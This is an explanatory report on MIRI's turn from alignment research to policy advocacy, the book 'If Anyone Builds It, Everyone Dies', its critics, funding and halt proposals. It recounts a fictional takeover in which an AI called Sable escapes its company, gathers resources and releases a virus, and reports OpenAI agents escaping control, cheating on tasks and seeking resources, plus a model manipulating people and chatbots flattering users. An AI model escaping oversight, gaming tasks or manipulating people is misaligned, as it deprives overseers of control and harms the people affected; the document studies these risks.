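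None of the announcements state his hours as technical lead. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he works for the centre one day a week as an adviser. He added that he might later do more to advise governments and AI developers, but wanted to concentrate on ARC's research for the next six months. His government work is also now narrower than the job he took in 2024, because when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board he agreed to stay out of all model evaluations.

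## MIRI's move from research to policy and public communication

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) noted Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute and announced that its own agent foundations researchers, the mathematicians it was best known for, were leaving. Over three and a half years, MIRI had shifted its focus from research to trying to persuade governments to stop the development of stronger models altogether.

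### The search for a new plan

At the end of 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in the 2017 project, and MIRI had nothing to replace it with. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's strategy post (MIRI, 2024) that the institute had kept supporting the project on a smaller scale and had not tried to expand the agent foundations team. Its leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating other researchers and writing up their views. *AGI Ruin* and Yudkowsky's late-2021 exchange with Christiano date from this period. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, such as Redwood Research.

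The institute also sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) summarized what readers had missed. Soares later admitted that morale had been low and that he had not seen many hopeful paths.

His remarks accompanied the leadership changes that MIRI announced in October 2023. Bourgon had been running the institute on a trial basis since February and officially since June, and Soares thought Bourgon would make better use of recent political openings. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, in recognition of the influence his views already had. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to spend as he chose. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist, to manage its research, and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Duleba had led large engineering teams at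 Google before becoming a relationship counsellor.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

MIRI had begun speaking to the general public early in 2023. On 29 March, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed an open letter released that day. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he said they were asking for too little. The field had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

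He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every GPU sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, governments would have to halve the limit every year to keep the same models out of reach. After five years, a fixed limit would permit models that had originally needed 32 times the legal amount.

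The passage on enforcement caused the most controversy. Yudkowsky wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some people claimed that he had proposed nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but conceded that attacking a country that had not signed the agreement would be extraordinary. He also argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose one should be honest about that.

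These notes correct the misreading, but the policy remains extremely dangerous. If a nuclear power ignored the threat, the alliance would have to back down or risk the war that Yudkowsky considered less bad than extinction by AI. Whether that risk is worth taking depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is, and on whether the data centre could cause it. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted this last one was available.

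The reaction surprised MIRI. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and Stewart reports that it prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Friends had also told Yudkowsky that people outside the AI industry, when they first heard that AI might cause extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than most of what he had heard from people in the industry.

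### The January 2024 strategy

Bourgon's strategy post set out policy as MIRI's main aim and communication as the means of achieving it. The institute would continue to fund research, but expected to give it a lower priority than policy and communication.

MIRI had become more worried about AI and less hopeful about alignment research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made it more plausible that a company could build a world-destroying system with few or no new algorithms. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. Bourgon judged that alignment research, including MIRI's, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

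People had also reacted to the warnings better than MIRI had predicted. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, had spoken publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

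Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This explains how a year of encouraging reactions could redirect an institute that remained so pessimistic, since a plan with a 2% chance of success is still worth choosing if the alternatives have 1%. But the comparison is unreliable, because nobody can estimate such small chances well, and most of MIRI's new evidence showed that people were paying attention, not that they agreed. For example, the three company heads who signed the statement continued to build more powerful models.

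MIRI mainly wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If there was too little political support for that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. A government can't act quickly if it doesn't know where the large chip clusters are or has no legal power to close them. MIRI thought a serious but survivable AI disaster might one day make politicians want to act, and that preparation would then matter.

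An off switch should be easier to agree on than a halt, since a politician can support it without believing that AI is dangerous yet. But somebody would still have to see a clear warning and use the switch in time. MIRI doubts that this would happen, and it has the same doubt about Christiano's approach. Because a halt agreed in advance doesn't depend on such a warning, MIRI prefers it and treats the off switch as a fallback.

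MIRI does not want the halt to last forever, and considers a future without superintelligence an enormous loss. But regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. Soares therefore suggested that scientists first try to make people more intelligent, or to run detailed copies of human brains on computers, because this work is much less risky and its success is easier to judge. He and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability, and should leave it to these smarter successors. Several readers of the strategy post doubted that either technology could arrive soon enough, while others thought gene editing might work within a few decades.

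### Persuading politicians without compromise

In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, Duleba stated that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late (MIRI, 2024). She worried that ordinary politics would weaken any serious law into an ineffective compromise. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

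Politicians and their staff were therefore the main audience. MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected officials respond to voters. It did not expect to win over most AI experts and did not think it needed to. It still wanted to talk to technical readers, partly because they were best able to find mistakes in its arguments.

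Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She answered that many other organisations already took a moderate line, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that the public could tell when someone was manipulating it. She also thought that only MIRI's full view could justify a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations. Her reasoning is coherent, but in 2024 MIRI had little evidence that bluntness would persuade legislators, and Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was new to this work and probably making some mistakes.

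Duleba planned to begin with material that would stay useful for years, including a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. Interviews and social media posts would then lead people to it. MIRI would not organise protests, which it thought others did better, and it did not want to make Yudkowsky any more famous, because demands on his time and energy were already holding MIRI back. It also chose not to build demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities. Duleba supported other groups that did so, but argued that by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities MIRI feared most, it would be too late. Christiano, by contrast, had listed convincing demonstrations of danger as one of the main ways aligned AI could help.

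MIRI found the plan hard to carry out. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that a team of two hired three more people in early 2024 and then struggled to publish. By spring, Duleba had concluded that disagreement about the audience was a major obstacle. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. The new website missed its planned launch dates in 2024. Journalists also asked for fewer interviews than in 2023, so some of the interest that had encouraged MIRI's change of direction had already faded.

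When MIRI posted its year-end update online (MIRI, 2024), a reader could find only two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky. A member of the communications team replied that the full list was longer but still quite small. Duleba stepped back at the end of the year to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would rather publish imperfect material on time than repeat the mistake.

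The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took up most of the MIRI communications team's effort in 2025. That December, MIRI promised a year of "ambitious experimentation" with new ways of reaching people in a notice titled *MIRI Comms is hiring*. One result was AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, which MIRI describes on its updates page as an experiment by its writers and analysts.

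### The researchers who left

Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up but become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was better to part.

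Demski (2024), one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and that discussions about the decision had used up much of his research time that year. He asked readers to support him with small regular donations through the website Patreon. He planned to continue studying when an AI that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that made it safe. This is difficult because the successor may be more intelligent than the original. A chess player can't predict the exact moves of a much stronger player, so he can trust one to play on his behalf only for general reasons, such as knowing that the stronger player also wants to win.

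Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's private research significantly, because the researchers did not get the outside reactions that public work receives, though some of his colleagues disagreed. It was also never clear to him what would happen if they found something good. This is only one person's view, but it adds a possible reason for MIRI's failure, which Soares had been unable to explain in 2020.

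When MIRI (2024) posted its June newsletter on LessWrong, a reader asked why an institute that wanted to gain time for humanity would not support research into the problems that humanity needed the time to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought the field was better off with that work. Supporters tried to set up a new organisation for the departing researchers, but it received little funding, and most of the researchers seemed likely to have to apply for money individually.

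In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the same MIRI employee who said the later research push had achieved essentially nothing called agent foundations a "slam dunk", because so many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. A programme that produced good research could still be closed, because Soares and Yudkowsky were asking whether the work would prevent a catastrophe within the years they expected to have.

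In the December 2025 post that opened the fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said it still did a small amount of in-house alignment research. By then, its technical governance team, which Thiergart and Peter Barnett had started in 2024, did most of what the institute called research. The team studies how governments could monitor and enforce limits on AI.

### Dissent inside and outside MIRI

The strategy post includes a dissent from Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, in a footnote headed "Lisa comments". She agreed that a push on policy and communication could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI was best at research and should keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people to run experiments. She wanted MIRI to work on questions such as how regulators could base safety standards on measurements, and to take the results to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at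 AI companies. She expected more from a growing scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI followed part of this advice when it created the governance team, which Thiergart led at first. Her doubts about the timing have also proved fairly well founded. Nearly two years later, MIRI reported that its conversations with politicians had become more productive and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. But it also reported that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

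Many readers praised the new strategy, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and only put people off technical research. Another wrote that by "giving up" on alignment, MIRI had already demoralised many young people who might have worked on it. A third also found the decision demoralising, but was carrying on anyway and did not blame MIRI. Nobody in these discussions offered figures, so it is hard to say how many researchers MIRI discouraged.

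The worry matters because a halt is useful only if people do something with the time. A reader of the June newsletter suggested that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. If a halt extends the available time from ten years to twenty, but pessimism halves the rate of progress, researchers achieve no more than they would have without the halt. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that today's rate matters less because they were relying on smarter people to do the work later, but those people would still benefit from earlier research.

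Another objection was that MIRI had given up on research too early. One reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of those people shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, until Einstein dropped the assumption and progress came suddenly. The reader thought a solution might be possible within ten years, about as long as MIRI's own researchers expected to have. Because so few people have tried, the field's failure is weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved in time. The Einstein example is less persuasive, since for every confusion that cleared up suddenly there may be several that lasted for centuries.

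Telling everyone that alignment is extremely hard could also damage MIRI's credibility. If the field then appeared to make progress, even illusory progress, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings. A MIRI employee accepted that people should trust the institute less if it turned out to be wrong. He added that politicians can easily confirm that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about it, but can't easily judge whether a solution is generations away. That is a good reason to base the public case on the claims politicians can check. Someone else in the discussion put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50% and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause. MIRI does not need to convince anyone of Yudkowsky's much higher estimate to win support for a halt, although the employee admitted that he would be far less keen on government intervention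 if he thought researchers might solve alignment in time.

### What the donations show

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. Spending was highest in 2020, when its staff was largest, and lowest in 2022, after it had cut back its research. MIRI therefore did not expand much when it changed strategy. Large donations from 2020 and 2021 paid for much of the transition, and in its 2024 year-end update MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve. It did not know how many donors to alignment research would also fund a political campaign.

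MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years' spending in reserve, so it set a target of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes the fundraiser and two much larger gifts that arrived early in 2026.

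| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 individual donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor, 2026 | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz, 2026 | $10 million | 61% |
| Total | $16.3 million | 100% |

The fundraiser brought in more than any other in MIRI's history, but less than six months of spending at the 2025 rate. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have held donations back, since people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave generously in earlier boom years. MIRI had just published a bestselling book, which should have made raising money easier.

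The new strategy attracted new donors. Of the roughly 350 people who gave, 195 had never given before and 155 had. But the returning donors gave 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, compared with about $3,500 for new donors. Many of MIRI's old supporters evidently accepted the change, though the figures don't show how many others stopped giving because of it.

Some potential donors were unconvinced, and during the fundraiser one asked for a list of MIRI's output in recent years with the cost of each project, as other charities provide. A MIRI employee replied that the institute preferred donors who would fund a range of unusual experiments, most of which would probably fail. This approach suits an organisation whose leaders think their own plan is unlikely to work, but it limits how many people will fund MIRI.

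Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave almost four fifths of the total. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which supported MIRI when it was still mainly a research organisation. His gift shows that a major funder of AI safety considers the campaign for a halt worth paying for, but it is not much evidence of how popular a halt is with anyone else.

The donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, from the $10 million it had expected to have left to about $26 million. That is enough for more than three years of spending at the level it planned for 2026. In December, MIRI had been unsure whether it could afford to add one or two people to its communications team or many more. It now said it could hire with much greater confidence.

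## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the campaign around it

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers that had been part of MIRI's communications plan since 2024. MIRI called it its major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone on Earth if its builders use something like current techniques and understand AI about as poorly as people do now. The title leaves out these two conditions. They say the prediction is not hyperbole.

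Much of the book's reasoning goes back to *AGI Ruin* and to Yudkowsky's older blog posts. The first part presents the argument, the second tells a story about an AI takeover, and the third explains why the authors think current safety plans will fail and what governments should do instead.

### The argument

When ordinary software goes wrong, programmers can usually find the faulty line. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI model "grown, not crafted" because its behaviour comes from gradient descent and isn't written line by line. Their online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that such a system therefore violates many assumptions people normally make about their inventions. In particular, developers can't open the model and type in an instruction to care about people.

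*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* next argues that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will tend to make it pursue goals, because persistence helps it succeed. The book also argues that the training doesn't determine which goals the system pursues, because it rewards only what the system does. A student who loves history and one who wants good grades may write the same exam answers, and the examiner can't tell them apart until the exams are over.

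To support this step, the book returns to Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, using sugar as the example. Our ancestors' taste for sugar led them to energy-rich food. Once people could make almost anything they liked, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that natural selection had favoured finding energy would not have predicted sucralose. The example shows that a mismatch in goals may stay hidden until a creature has new options, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals would be bad for people.

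Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few goals are best achieved by a world full of happy people. In their view, a superintelligence would have as little reason to preserve humanity as builders have to make sure that a house contains a prime number of stones, since nothing builders want depends on that number. They consider whether it might find people useful, trade with them, keep them as pets or simply not bother to kill them, and they reject each possibility.

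They also argue that humanity would lose a conflict. *The Problem*, a free MIRI essay that makes a similar case, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from nothing and was better than any human player within three days. Neither fact is strong evidence about who would win a war. A neuron does more than a transistor, so an AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, and Go has fixed rules that let a program practise against itself endlessly. But both facts make it hard to believe that AI will stop improving when it reaches human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted *The Problem* on LessWrong a month before the book came out, and say they wrote it independently of the book. However, Yudkowsky and Soares are among its six authors,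 so it is not independent support.

The last step in the argument is that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't repair the probe once it is far away, and conditions in space always differ somewhat from those in the laboratory. Developers can test weak AI systems as often as they like, but the first one able to defeat humanity will face a situation that no earlier system has faced.

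### The fictional scenario

The story takes up about fifty pages. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which escapes onto computers the company doesn't control and gathers money and human helpers. It releases an engineered virus, and the survivors come to depend on Sable. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent, and everyone dies. One reader complained in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* that the plot holes were "big enough to put a data center through", but said the story still made the general argument easier to accept.

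The story can't prove that a superintelligence would win. It gives readers one answer to a common question, which is how a program in a data centre could hurt anyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of today's AI methods, objected that the authors keep multiplying improbabilities. The AI has to decide to make biological weapons, everyone it blackmails has to give in, and the authorities have to miss all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that Sable tries many approaches, expects some to fail and keeps others in reserve. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

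1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

So a long list of unlikely events in one story doesn't make a takeover unlikely. But the plans would not be fully independent, because people might stop several at once if they discovered Sable early and shut down the computers it was using. Mowshowitz doubts that people would do this, and reports that some readers found the story unrealistic for the opposite reason. They thought Sable had to work too hard for control that people would probably hand to it.

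### Objections and replies

Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is true. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that it is not. It describes the case as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises, and argues that the book's idea of intelligence already contains its conclusion. This is partly right. If "superintelligence" means something better than people at everything, including strategy, then almost by definition it would probably win a conflict. But the definition doesn't settle the empirical questions of whether today's companies can build such a thing and what it would want.

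Marcus also argued that existing AIs have shown no malice, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference rather than malice, like that of a builder towards the ants on a building site. Marcus's other main objection was that a superintelligence would not be certain to win a war with humanity. Mowshowitz disagreed, but added that a large chance of losing is already a good reason not to build a superintelligence. Marcus accepts that alignment is unsolved and very hard, that a rogue AI is possible, and that governments should be more worried than they are.

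The most detailed criticism came from Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argued that the way developers grow AI may make it less alien, because today's models learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When models have behaved badly, their motives have been easy to recognise. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product. The book's own example, a Microsoft chatbot persona called Sydney, acted like a jealous lover when it tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Companies have largely fixed that problem. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility was extremely rare.

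Collier's objection weakens the comparison with evolution, since natural selection did not train our ancestors on examples of what to want. It adds to Christiano's earlier point about animal breeding, which Yudkowsky had answered by noting that evolution is the only known precedent for general intelligence. Collier expected Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that methods which worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones. She agreed, but thought they should have told readers that the methods exist. Predicting the writing of kind people is also different from being kind. The good behaviour of current models is therefore some evidence against alien goals, but it comes from systems that could not have taken over even if they had tried.

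Collier also had a historical complaint. In 2006, Yudkowsky still expected programmers to craft AI by hand, but he already thought it would end up with strange values because they would change drastically while it rapidly improved itself. If that argument is right, it makes little difference that developers now grow AI instead. She concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about modern systems when these help their case and ignore them otherwise. The book does little to help a newcomer decide whether their conclusion has survived such a large change in technology because it is robust or because its supporters are unwilling to revise it.

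Collier's central objection concerns the line between weak and strong systems. She argued that "one shot" makes sense only if AI improves so abruptly that studying existing models teaches almost nothing about a superintelligence. She found two sentences about such a fast takeoff in the introduction, but no defence of the idea. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Collier wrote that people will get more than one attempt if progress is continuous.

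Yudkowsky replied to an early version of Collier's review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to Mowshowitz, Harms denied that fast takeoff is a key part of MIRI's case. Harms also argued that several AIs of similar strength would make matters worse, because they would leave less margin for error and less room to invest in safety. Mowshowitz pointed out that Sable doesn't improve itself explosively.

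Both sides are partly right. Gradual progress doesn't remove the critical test, because there must still be a first system that could take over. But it makes practice on earlier systems more valuable. If the first dangerous model is only slightly stronger than the one before, lessons from the earlier model will probably carry over, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why they wouldn't.

In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano, who had been one of the main defenders of the view that progress would be gradual, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. A year might bring many warnings but leave too little time to act on them, so Collier's argument that progress will be continuous is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

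Some alignment researchers objected more to what the book leaves out. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who had tested iterated amplification with Christiano in 2018, called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. He would happily recommend the book but advised readers to skip the third part. The book did not persuade him of its thesis because it left out counterarguments he considered crucial. Mowshowitz took Shlegeris's main point to be that the world may change in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence.

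AI that helps with alignment research would be one such change, and Christiano's plan depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be so capable that its makers would already need to trust it. They compare today's optimistic plans to alchemists' talk of turning lead into gold. Collier, who knows the history, answers that real alchemical texts are painfully specific and read much like lab notes. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is a strong objection to letting an AI do the whole job, but a weaker one to using AI for smaller tasks, such as finding errors in proposals, because a person can often confirm an error without trusting the AI that found it.

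Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, thought the book would give people a bad picture of what to do. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he favoured a "kitchen sink" approach, trying many ways of reducing the risk at once. He also wanted strategies that would not worsen other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. He listed "Paul", almost certainly Christiano, among the people he understood to broadly share this view. This is a second-hand account of Christiano's views on strategy, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the book.

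### How certain is it?

Even sympathetic reviewers thought the title claims too much. In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz wanted to insert "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agreed with the title. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found the main claims overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting down AI development, but called the book "a much-needed missing piece". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes the same complaint in its headline.

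The objection that failed against the Sable story works better here. Sable needs only one plan to succeed, but the authors' argument needs every step to hold. The AI's goals must differ from what its makers intended, those goals must leave no room for people, the AI must win, and nobody can have fixed the problem beforehand. A reader who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 66% sure of the conclusion:

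0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If a reader is 80% sure of each step, the overall probability is 41%. To reach 95%, the reader would need to be almost 99% sure of every step. The reviews give good reasons to be less sure than that, particularly about the AI's goals and about how much people can learn from weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they are reporting what they believe, and that the situation is not hopeless, since nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still choose not to. Soares finds it strange when someone building AI gives it a 25% chance of killing everyone but doesn't add that the world would be better off if everybody were stopped. In October 2026 he said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a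 decade*). That forecast is less certain than the book's title because it also has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence within those ten years.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, October 2026 | Above 50% | Humanity has less than ten years left |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within the next year |
| "Nostream", a reviewer of the book, 2025 | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
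| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI |

Christiano's figure is much lower than Soares's, but it covers a much shorter period. A 10% risk every year for ten years would compound to about 65%. Christiano did not say that the risk would stay constant, though, and he thinks many people might survive a takeover. Such estimates can vary widely even when they come from the same expert. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton once giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and another time putting the risk above 50%.

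The difference between a 10% risk and near-certainty matters for policy. If everyone will die unless governments stop AI development, a measure that would cut the risk by a third in other circumstances is almost worthless. If the risk is 10%, the same measure is very valuable, and it has to be compared with a halt that may cost a lot and never happen. Mowshowitz thinks even an estimate of 10–20% should make people want to wait before building superintelligence. MacAskill and Shlegeris take the risk seriously but would choose different policies.

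People can also support waiting without believing the book's title. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who recommended the book despite seeing significant holes in its main argument, was most worried about what would happen if developers solved alignment. He thought that even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst. The book gives this danger little attention, although it might persuade people who expect developers to solve alignment.

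### How far the book reached

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to Mowshowitz, soon after publication it was eighth among nonfiction titles on Apple Books in the United States and second in Britain. MIRI says that it also made Audible's list of the best of the year and The New Yorker's list of the best books of the year so far, and that interviews with the authors, including those with Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, have received millions of views. But MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned. Reviewers disagreed about the writing as well as the argument. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read.

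People who rarely agree endorsed the book, including the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. A retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council also praised it. A year later, the left-leaning outlet Zeteo published Soares's (2026) *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* and commissioned a reply from a sceptic. This breadth should help MIRI, because neither American party can easily dismiss the warning as belonging to the other. However, people could endorse the book without accepting its thesis. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised it as an account of "very real risks", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, wrote that the issue demands attention.

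In December 2025, MIRI reported conversations with members of Congress. Representative Brad Sherman gave a more public sign of interest in January 2026, when he held up the book in Congress.

Sales and views measure attention, not how many people changed their minds. MIRI's staff had the impression that strangers, friends and policymakers were more aware of the danger and took it more seriously than before. They may be right, but people talking to MIRI have reasons to be polite, and ChatGPT and its rivals were also making the public think about AI. The reader who complained about the plot holes said the book had changed his mind. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* says its writer became more worried but was not convinced. Both reviewers had chosen to read the book and write about it, so their reactions are weak evidence of how ordinary voters would respond.

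A fair test would give the book or one of the interviews to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions some weeks later. Researchers could also test whether the evolution comparison or the Sable story persuades anyone. In December 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked. It had already devoted most of a year's communications effort to the book, its largest bet, without a reliable way to tell whether the message was persuasive.

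For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people use its existing material. It also planned to spend more time responding to the news, which its AI StopWatch channel now does. MIRI promotes the documentary *The AI Doc* on its website.

### The authors' view a year later

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reviewed the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They first described the spread of AI agents that can do software tasks lasting hours, which fits METR's measurements. They also wrote that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software.

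Independent evidence supports part of the claim about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In April, Mythos also became the first model to beat a small test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, though the network was weakly defended. The description "nation-state-level" therefore went beyond what the public tests showed. A seven-month jump supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a dangerous ability can arrive earlier than people expect, but it is far smaller than the sudden leap Collier thought they needed.

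The anniversary post gives more space to the agents that escaped OpenAI's control. Yudkowsky and colleagues follow the events from May, when agents began breaking loose inside the company, through the attacks on other companies in July. They also mention an incident in which one of Anthropic's models manipulated people. They write that groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, and that the agents chose leaders, pressured one another and investigated their own mortality. Yudkowsky and colleagues use Dwarkesh Patel's term for the groups, AI "civilizations", which makes the events sound more like the Sable story than the bare facts do.

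The escape and the attack on Hugging Face did happen, and METR's staff studied the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. The incident is good evidence that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they want, but weaker evidence for alien goals. Agents probably cheat on tasks because training rewarded high scores, which is as easy to understand as Collier's flattering chatbots. People also survived the agents' failure and could study what went wrong. Christiano had predicted that weaker systems would provide this kind of warning, but OpenAI did not disclose the problem until the end of July, more than two months after it began.

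## MIRI's proposals for an international halt

MIRI's book calls on governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and the institute's Technical Governance Team tries to work out how they could. In May 2025 the team published its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which lists about 400 open questions and compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

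In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario they prefer, countries build the off switch that MIRI proposed in 2024 and eventually use it to halt dangerous AI development. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. This would require each project's security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and damage it.

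| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
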